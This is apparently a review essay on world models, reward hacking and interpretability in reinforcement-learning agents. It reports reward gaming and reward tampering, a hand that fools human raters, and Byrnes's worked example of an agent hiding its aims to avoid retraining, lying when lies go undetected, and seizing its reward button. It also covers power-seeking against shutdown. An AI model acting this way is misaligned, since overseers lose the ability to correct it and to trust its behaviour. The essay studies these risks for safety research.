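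*Dream to Remember* (2026), which trains robot policies, describes precautions against this kind of exploitation. The researchers did not optimise a policy in one of their world models because that model was not accurate enough. In another, the reward counted the imagined steps at which a classifier judged the task solved. They stopped each imagined run once the classifier's confidence passed 0.90, partly so that the policy could not keep collecting reward after finishing the task.

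There is also some evidence that the problem can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that had to swing up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and planning again at every step, an explanation consistent with the safe horizon. But this is a single simple task, and the paper acknowledges that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

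### Plans that fail and hacks that succeed

Unlike the Doom agent, which earned its high score only in prediction, the Coast Runners boat from Section 1 earned its points in the actual game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes how the boat circled in a lagoon and timed its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

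Further experience can correct the maze robot's behavior, but it reinforces the boat's. The maze robot gets no reward when it drives into the wall, and if it is still learning, its world model can learn from the collision that the wall is solid. The boat gets points when it hits a target, so RL makes the circling more likely. A more accurate world model would stop the maze robot from making its bad plan, but it would help a planning version of the boat time its turns. The designer gets a competent agent with the wrong aim only if the hacking succeeds, as the boat's does.

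A plan that fails can still cause harm while the agent carries it out. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person. A prediction error caused this harm, but the car had not searched for a plan that exploited the error.

The distinction is less clear in simulators. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, RL agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their troops. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues class this with the Doom case, as an agent exploiting its environment instead of its objective. For safety, it seems more important whether the trick keeps working where people use the agent. Leaving the control area worked in StarCraft II until the researchers changed the simulator,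 while extinguishing fireballs never worked in Doom itself.

Agents can also hack their rewards when a person judges the results. In one experiment, people watched videos of a robot hand and rewarded it for appearing to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. This hack did no damage, and Marklund and colleagues describe known reward hacks as typically benign. The formal definition also covers more serious cases, such as an agent that tampers with the sensor reporting its reward or a language model that cheats on its tests.

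### Do more capable agents hack more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: regulating traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks on each proxy, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

For five of the nine proxies, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the on-ramp problem from Section 4 with average speed as the proxy, smaller networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little, while only the larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen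 a sensible policy and no sign that larger networks would behave differently.

Pan and colleagues also varied the agents' ability in other ways. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task lowered the true reward and left the proxy about the same. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards, then lowered the true one. Most of the proxies were good by ordinary standards, since they usually had a clear positive correlation with the true reward across repeated runs, even in tasks where the agent ended up hacking the proxy.

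Whether all five cases count as failures depends on what the researchers took the true reward to be. In the insulin task, the proxy rewarded reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks did this better. They failed on the true reward, the cost of treatment, because they used more insulin. Many patients would prefer the "hacked" policy. In the pandemic task, the agent failed by imposing restrictions early, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but ignored the political consequences. The three traffic failures are more convincing. Greater ability also sometimes helped. When the proxy rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and so also scored more points in the game.

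None of these agents planned with a world model. The experiments show that agents can hack their rewards without planning or language, and that hacking can get worse as policies get better at their task. Search also makes agents better at their task, so it might make hacking worse too, but these experiments did not test that.

Hacking was also difficult to detect. Pan and colleagues gave several detectors a trusted policy and had them flag suspicious policies by how much their choices of action differed from the trusted one's. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the detectors scored from 45% to 89%, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. As Laidlaw and colleagues found with penalties on actions, a policy can do great damage through choices that each look nearly normal.

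### Repairing the world model

Researchers have more remedies for model exploitation than for reward hacking, but each has a drawback. The 2026 survey *World Models* lists short imagined runs as a common remedy, because they give errors less time to build up. DreamerV3 limits its imagined runs to 15 steps, but it must then rely on its critic to estimate any later rewards.

Another remedy is to collect new data with the updated policy. As a policy changes during training, it reaches situations that the original data did not cover, and a fixed world model fails most often there. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot system, World-VLA-Loop, that feeds the updated policy's runs back into its world model for this reason. This requires running an unproven policy, which may be expensive or dangerous. An agent that learns only from recordings,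 as Dreamer 4 did, does not collect new data to correct its world model.

Designers can also make the agent avoid plans whose outcomes its model can't predict reliably. In an ensemble, several models learn from the same data, starting from different random settings, and the designer uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Suppose two out of three models predict a gap in the maze wall and the third predicts a solid wall. The average value of the wall plan is (0.729 + 0.729 + 0)/3 = 0.486, just above the real route's 0.478, so the robot would still choose the wall plan if the designer only averaged the predictions. If the designer also subtracts the standard deviation of the three values, 0.344, the wall plan's value falls to 0.142 and the robot takes the real route.

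MOPO penalises disagreement in this way. MOReL halts an imagined run when uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly. All three methods make the agent more cautious. If the gap in the wall were real but rare in the recordings, the robot would still value it at 0.142 and take the long way. The penalty also depends on the models disagreeing, so if all three models predicted the same imaginary gap, there would be no penalty.

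Better measures of uncertainty help somewhat. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* trains a score for how much to trust each imagined step. Discarding the fifth of steps with the lowest scores removed 11% of the prediction error, compared with 3.6% for a simpler measure based on randomness in the predictions.

*RENEW* repairs the world model itself, with human judgement about physics. A person who couldn't demonstrate how to solve a maze can still see that robots don't pass through walls. The method shows two possible outcomes of a move and asks which is more realistic. The model's predicted probability that the person will choose outcome A over outcome B is

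p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each outcome. If the model gives 0.8 to passing through the wall and 0.2 to bumping into it, it predicts a 20% chance that the person will choose the bump. When the person does choose it, training raises the probability of the bump. The wording of the question matters. Someone asked which run was better at the task might choose the three-step run through the wall, and that answer would reinforce the exploit.

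Learning a world model from such answers alone took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 observed moves. Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. The researchers trained models of mazes on 500 observed moves each, then used 1,600 labels to repair them, asking mostly about squares where an ensemble of three models disagreed. The table gives the share of moves that the models predicted correctly.

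| Maze size | Before repair | 1,600 labels, squares chosen at random | 1,600 labels, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while a larger set of labels for randomly chosen positions made it worse. On two simple tasks with continuous motion, however, random choice did better than RENEW in one of two settings.

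The labels came from a program that knew the true rules, so nobody knows yet how well the method works with people, who get tired and make mistakes. 1,600 labels is also not a small number for such small worlds, since a 20 × 20 maze has at most 1,600 combinations of square and move. The researchers measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not report whether a planner stopped exploiting the repaired models. A model with 94.9% accuracy could still make dozens of wrong predictions about a large maze, and the maze robot needed only one wrong prediction to exploit.

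This kind of repair would not have stopped the Coast Runners boat from circling. The circling obeyed the game's physics, so a person comparing two videos for realism would have had no reason to mark it down. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. They would use a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then check the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

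## Can people understand what these agents represent?

RENEW, the repair method in Section 5, relies on a person to look at two predicted outcomes and pick the realistic one. This is easy if each prediction is a picture of a maze. But MuZero predicts an array of numbers, so a designer has to work out what the numbers stand for to know what outcome the agent is predicting.

People often call the internal representations of these agents alien. This could mean that the network lacks human concepts, that it has them but they are hard to find, or that it has them and also uses others that people lack. Researchers have tested these possibilities mostly in chess, where players have spent centuries naming concepts.

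### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Its search uses the true rules of chess rather than a learned world model, and its network supplies a policy and a value estimate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) looked for human chess concepts in this network.

They used linear probes. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe predicts a concept as

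w · z + b

where z is the list of activations, and w and b are weights fitted to examples. The team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, and tested it on new positions. The labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for such things as king safety, and from 116 further concepts that the team programmed. A score of r² = 1 means that the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0.

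Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer of a well-trained network, but with a very low r² early in training. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

The probes did not detect some concepts at all, many of them about pawns. But a low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because a probe with few non-zero weights may miss information that is spread over many squares. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's evaluation did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search deals with it, while AlphaZero's network seems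 to take the capture into account, so the two programs evaluate positions slightly differently.

A probe shows that information is available in the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have found something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

Human concepts can be harder to find in later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre reached about 85% in early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's representations become alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar drop for some concepts in AlphaZero, but suggest that the later layers may have used the information and then discarded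 it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. Accuracy for one concept, a knight on a secure advanced square, fell from 84% to 72%. Probes may therefore be less reliable in unfamiliar positions, where an overseer would need them most.

### Concepts that world champions had to learn

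A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own choices instead. In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The team looked for the vector v with the smallest total weight that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

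at every step t, where z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along a rejected one. (The trivial answer v = 0 doesn't count.) Such a vector picks out something that the preferred line has more of, without anyone having to say what it is.

Most of these vectors were of little use, so the team filtered them. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The concept also had to be novel, meaning that the team could reconstruct its vector better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This second filter removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

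Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players normally avoid this trade, and it works here only because of the pawn move.

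The study gives some evidence that AlphaZero uses concepts people lack and that people can learn them. But only four players took part, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out. The filters also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so we don't know whether AlphaZero has others that are harder to teach.

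Even the teachable concepts were hard to name. The researchers describe one as roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. This is a problem for oversight because a person may learn to predict an agent's choices from examples and still be unable to write a rule that permits or forbids them.

### Plans in networks without a world model

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC that learned the game by reinforcement learning. DRC has no separate world model and no built-in search, yet agents of this type do better at Sokoban than MuZero.

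In each layer, DRC's network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Researchers trained probes to predict from these numbers whether a box would later leave the square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

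The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations so that the probes would detect a plan to take the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they added random vectors. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, still far more often than random edits. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the network uses the information the probes detect.

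Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans of a closely related network without probes. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of planned routes. When the team erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The weights between the route channels extend a route one square at a time and stop it at obstacles, which amounts to part of a world model that nobody designed. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, though it was trained on 10-by-10 boards. The team could not work out what 21 of the channels do.

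Look-ahead also appears in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined its policy network, which proposes moves without searching. In difficult puzzles, changing the activations on squares that mattered only later in the winning line had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate choice. The paper did not test whether the network compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits the network learned in training can override look-ahead when it chooses a move.

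A designer therefore can't rule out planning by leaving the world model out of an agent's design.

### How the training objective affects what people can read

Almost everything on a chess or Sokoban board matters for winning, so a network that plays well is likely to represent it. But a value-equivalent model may ignore anything that doesn't affect reward, such as the broken vases in Section 2. It should at least predict reward well. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout.

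Researchers compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate. Errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were larger for actions that the agent rarely took. The researchers then let the search explore without guidance from the policy network. In the pole task, this unguided search worked to some extent with the learned model, but far less well than with the true rules. In the other two tasks, it failed completely with the learned model.

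MuZero normally avoids this problem because its policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. This limits model exploitation without any human data, somewhat like the reference policies in Section 4, except that the reference is the agent's own usual behaviour. But a designer who uses the model to predict what would happen if the agent did something unusual will get an especially unreliable answer. He and colleagues caution that models with other training objectives may behave differently.

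*UniZero* (2024) notes that the hidden states MuZero predicts can drift away from those it later computes from the real observations. A probe trained on the computed states might therefore misread the predicted ones.

One way to examine an agent's hidden states is to add a decoder that turns them into pictures. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) did this for MuZero in two board games and three Atari games. The model became less accurate over longer simulations, and its hidden states were better in the board games than in Atari. Adding a decoder may not reduce performance much. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model more faithful without fundamentally changing the role of planning. But the network also learns from the decoder's error, so the pictures come from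 a modified MuZero.

DreamerV3 has a decoder, and other world models that predict images are also fairly easy to interpret. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and the score, and more complex probes did only slightly better. Shifting the activations in the direction a probe had found changed the model's predictions accordingly.

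Reconstruction isn't always necessary for understanding what an agent represents. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) describes a robot-navigation model that learns to predict its own internal representation of the near future. Decoders trained afterwards recovered depth, free space and the layout of objects more accurately from its prediction for 0.4 seconds ahead than from the features that four standard image encoders computed from the actual future image. A robot needs this information to avoid collisions, so finding it in the model's prediction is less surprising than finding the colour of the walls would be.

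| System | World model | What researchers have read from it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | none learned; search uses the true rules | human chess concepts and some new ones |
| Leela's policy network | none | later moves in a winning line |
| DRC in Sokoban | none separate, but part of one inside the policy | planned routes |
| MuZero | learned from reward, value and policy | pictures, with a decoder added in training |
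| IRIS and DIAMOND | learned from images | object positions and scores |

A picture of the future an agent expects doesn't show why the agent wants that future. If the mouse in Section 1 had been a planner with a decoder, its designers would have seen a picture of a mouse in a corner with some cheese. That picture would look the same whether the mouse wanted the corner or the cheese, so the designers would also have had to examine the value function.

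### Do capable networks end up with the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, supports a general argument that designers will find familiar concepts in any capable agent. According to the hypothesis, the world itself makes certain summaries useful. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects at a distance. Any system that needs to predict those effects would benefit from using the same few numbers, whether or not it has learned physics from human text.

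The Platonic representation hypothesis makes a related claim about neural networks. It proposes that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design and learn from different kinds of data (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). We can measure this convergence with, for example, 1,000 captioned photographs. For each photograph, we list the ten others that an image model represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption using a language model. Unrelated lists would share about 1% of their entries. The lists from larger and better models tend to overlap more.

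Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size even when there is no real agreement. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores from shuffled data, in which photographs no longer matched their captions. With this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. There was still agreement about which items are close neighbours, but not about how close they are.

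Researchers still dispute this result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the evidence of overall convergence, because it is applied to the best match among many layers. They consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that they might be converging to the statistics of their data rather than to a single underlying reality.

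*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first defining when two representations count as the same. If any linear transformation between them is allowed, a match can be almost automatic. With 1,000 inputs and the 16,384 activations of an AlphaZero layer, some linear map will usually reproduce any other network's output on those inputs exactly. Models of different designs will generally fail a stricter test that requires distances to match.

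The experiments with images and captions are weak evidence about planning agents, since people chose what to photograph and write about. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned many human chess concepts without human games, though it had the same rules and goal as human players. An agent whose reward ignores vases has much less reason to develop a concept of a broken vase, particularly if its model is value equivalent. The case for convergence is stronger for DreamerV3, which has to reconstruct the whole image.

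### A blind spot in superhuman Go

An agent can do well in ordinary play without having the concept a person would credit it with. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Although these adversaries don't play Go well, they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by setting up positions in which it makes serious blunders. In the best-known attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it while KataGo keeps playing as if the ring were safe. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the same attack, which also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

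The weakness is hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring attack.

A strong human player can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo's notion of a safe group therefore differs from the human one, although the two agree in nearly every normal game. KataGo may have an incomplete version of the human concept rather than an alien one, and that version fails on a shape that rarely came up in training. For safety, the difference matters less than the fact that an ordinary test would not detect it. A probe for "this group is safe" could score very well on positions from human games,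 like those that McGrath and colleagues used for chess, and nobody would notice that the concept fails on rings. KataGo's search uses the true rules of Go, so the errors come from the network's judgement of which positions are good, not from a faulty world model.

### What text adds

Researchers who study language models have an advantage because text already contains names for the concepts they look for. To find the pattern of activity for sarcasm, they can compare the network's activations on sarcastic and sincere sentences, and they can use the same method for many of the character traits in Section 3. For AlphaZero, the labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine whose programmers had already turned chess knowledge into formulas. No such program exists for a household robot that learned from reward alone. Somebody would have to label thousands of situations as "the child is in the way"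 or "the vase is about to fall" before researchers could use a probe to look for those concepts.

But people can read a language model's output without understanding the computation that produced it. Suppose a model recommends a supplier because similar recommendations earned reward in training, then writes a paragraph about low prices. The paragraph is easy to understand and may be true, but it doesn't explain the choice. To find out whether price mattered, researchers would have to change the price, or the activations that represent it, and see whether the recommendation changed. Bush's team did this kind of test on the Sokoban agent, which doesn't produce text.

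The Sokoban agent was an easy case, however, because each number in its memory belongs to a square on the board, so a planned route appears as a path across the board. A language model's activations aren't laid out this way, and a robot's plans for dealing with people probably wouldn't be either.

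## What would a capable planner do with a slightly wrong goal?

Designers who can't read an agent's plans can still try to predict them from how the agent learns and chooses. Byrnes predicts that a sufficiently capable planner would be ruthless by default, and would lie, steal or kill whenever that helped it achieve its goal, even if the goal sounded harmless.

### The argument for ruthlessness

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Section 1) argues that competence must have an explanation, that only imitation or consequentialist planning can explain it, and that planning is ruthless unless something in the objective prevents it.

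The first step is hard to dispute. Readers questioned the second and suggested other sources of competence. A language model could think at length and then train on its best answers, or a conventional program could call language models many times. People also learn a lot by being surprised, which is neither imitation nor planning. Byrnes replied that small mistakes would compound if a model trained on its own answers for many rounds. He argued that a model that kept its discoveries only in notes would struggle too, much as a newcomer can't absorb linear algebra in an hour from a predecessor's notes. His replies are forecasts about what such systems can achieve. The claim that competence has only two sources rests mainly on nobody having found a third.

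"Consequentialist" also covers two kinds of agent here. MuZero ranks predicted outcomes before it moves, while the CoinRun agent from Section 1 follows habits that training selected by their results, without ranking outcomes itself. An agent like the CoinRun one may keep a harmless habit even when a ruthless alternative would earn more reward, because it never tried the alternative in training. The argument that planning leads to ruthlessness is therefore more convincing for agents like MuZero.

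Suppose the maze robot can reach its charger in three moves by knocking over a vase, or in four by going round it. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.81 and the long one 0.729. The planner accounts only for what is in its objective, which doesn't include the vase, so the robot breaks it. If the designer subtracts 0.1 for breaking the vase on the first move, the short route falls to 0.71 and the robot goes round.

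Lying is harder to penalise, because a reward function can only punish lies that somebody detects. As Byrnes puts it, planning turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose an agent gains 1 point of reward from each lie but loses 5 if the lie is detected. If people detect 30% of lies, the agent loses 0.5 points on the average lie, so it tells the truth, but if they detect only 10%, it gains 0.5 and has a reason to lie.

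One reader thought that training would favour real honesty, because someone who only pretends to care about his friends has to maintain two stories, and other people are good at noticing. Byrnes answered that maintaining two stories is easy, since people discuss a television character and the actor who plays him in the same conversation. He argued that a scheming agent can see what earns an honest agent reward and do the same, assuming that overseers can't read the agent's thoughts. A skilful schemer therefore need not earn less than an honest agent, but it doesn't follow that training would produce the schemer. If deception takes any effort and overseers check closely, honesty could have a slight advantage.

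Humans are a counterexample, because they plan and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and explains it by social instincts that evolution built into the human reward function. He thinks humans show that a solution probably exists, though he allows that it might require growing up with a human body in a human community. He also says he would be confused if a company trained a model by RLVR alone, starting from random weights, and it turned out not to be ruthless.

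### Train, observe, correct

RL developers already deal with wrong goals by watching what the trained agent does. If they don't like the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and train again. For the Coast Runners boat, they could add rewards along the course or remove the targets in the lagoon. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, and expects it to work long enough for companies to make a lot of money from RL agents.

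Retraining an agent to correct its goal will probably fail once the agent can plan around its programmers. Suppose openly pursuing a wrong goal would be worth 10 by the agent's value function, but there is a 90% chance that the programmers would notice at once and retrain it. If the agent expects nothing of value after retraining, this plan is worth 1. Behaving well for a month and then pursuing the goal when nobody can stop it is worth 6 after discounting, so the agent chooses that plan. The programmers see a month of good behaviour and find nothing to correct.

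To hide its aims successfully, an agent needs a world model that predicts how people will react, a long enough planning horizon, actions that can affect the outcome, and a value function that gives weight to what happens after the tests. An agent that met these conditions only partly might try to hide its aims and fail, which would warn the developers. Byrnes expects them to treat the failure as one more bug and retrain until it disappears. Retraining might remove the wrong goal or only the clumsy attempt at hiding it, and the next test could look the same in either case.

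A reader of the essay suggested that commercial pressure would force developers to solve the problem before they could build a very capable agent, because an agent that games its rewards writes papers that look good but are wrong, and code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Byrnes replied with the example of a reward button. A person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only once the money is in the bank. The agent has a strong incentive to do the job properly, but the arrangement works only until the agent can take the button for itself.

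The button works for any job whose results people can eventually check. Byrnes concedes that it would be useless for alignment research, because the agent would learn to produce arguments that convince people, and people have often believed wrong arguments about alignment. So the reader may be right about work whose errors stay hidden, but a company could still profit from an agent with a wrong goal in the many jobs where people eventually find the errors.

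### What the agent would pursue

A planner with a learned value function ranks its plans by that function, which only approximates the reward it was trained on. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though the brain's reward system would reward taking it. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect and so effectively edits their reward function. We approve because we take the person's side, but a programmer whose agent edited its own reward function would lose a means of controlling the agent.

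Langosco and colleagues showed how a critic's learned values can differ from the reward it was trained on. In CoinRun, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin always lay beside the wall at the end of the level. The researchers compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

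The policy had learned a different goal from the critic's, and neither goal was the coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before it. A planner that chose its moves by this critic would presumably have stopped at the wall.

Agents can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. In another game, keys open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so more keys nearly always meant more reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it already had.

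Several goals may also fit an agent's training equally well. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour more often than shape, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour. The researchers expect training to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that offer more frequent signs of success.

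It is unclear how strongly the coin still attracts the CoinRun agent. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

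These agents had stopped learning by the time of the tests. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that agents that keep learning usually correct such mistakes. An agent that ran to the wall and got nothing would soon value the wall less. He sees two exceptions. The agent may take an action that can't be undone, such as editing its reward function or releasing a copy of itself. It may also deliberately avoid ever trying an option, like the drug, so that the reward can't change its values.

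### Reward itself, or a proxy for it?

One of Byrnes's readers expected a very capable agent to pursue a complicated proxy that predicted reward in training but leads to strange outcomes in new situations. Byrnes instead thinks that strong RL finds things that actually trigger the reward. Nobody watching humans 100,000 years ago would have predicted ice cream, video games or fentanyl, but all three satisfy human drives very effectively. The reader replied that the human reward function still leaves many questions open, such as whether a mind running on a computer matters, and that a very intelligent agent would face a lot of them.

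Another reader expected a clever agent to pursue the reward signal directly. Suppose an agent gets its reward when someone presses a red button on the wall. Byrnes thinks it would probably try to take control of the button, but wouldn't necessarily break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it knew how the wiring worked. Its current values favour button presses, and knowing about the wire wouldn't change them, just as understanding how a drug works doesn't make anyone addicted. If it short-circuited the wire once, its values would change and it would want to do it again. The reader found this too delicate to rely on, since a slightly smarter agent might care about something slightly closer to the signal.

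In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by showing the camera a piece of paper with a 1 on it.

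Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and γ is 0.99. Continuing as before gives a discounted return of about 60, while a constant reward of 1 gives 100. Even if the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of only 10%, the test raises its expected return by about 4 and takes only a moment's effort. If the paper works, the agent has a reason to keep it there and to stop anyone from removing it.

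This informal argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, and must plan rationally under uncertainty, including about the benefits of experiments. It must have no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis, and must lose little by running the test. To keep control of the reward, it must also have a rich enough set of actions and be able to outwit the people who try to stop it.

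Byrnes's button agent violates the second assumption. It ranks plans by values it has already learned, and doesn't work out which hypothesis about its reward would yield the most reward. MuZero and DreamerV3 are similar in that they learn to predict reward and value from experience without keeping rival explanations for them. Either kind of agent would have a reason to resist people who try to take away what it pursues. The difference still matters to a designer, because an agent that wants button presses will work for whoever controls the button, while one that pursues some unknown proxy may not.

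### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Instrumental convergence would make the exact goal less important, because agents with very different goals would all try to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems. They define the power of a situation s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s and V*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from there. E is the average over many possible reward functions. A situation has high power if an agent in it could do well at many different goals.

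Suppose the maze robot is at a junction. Turning left switches it off for good. Turning right leads to a hall from which it can enter any of three bays and stay there. If the reward for each place is drawn at random between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of one such reward. The hall has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three such rewards.

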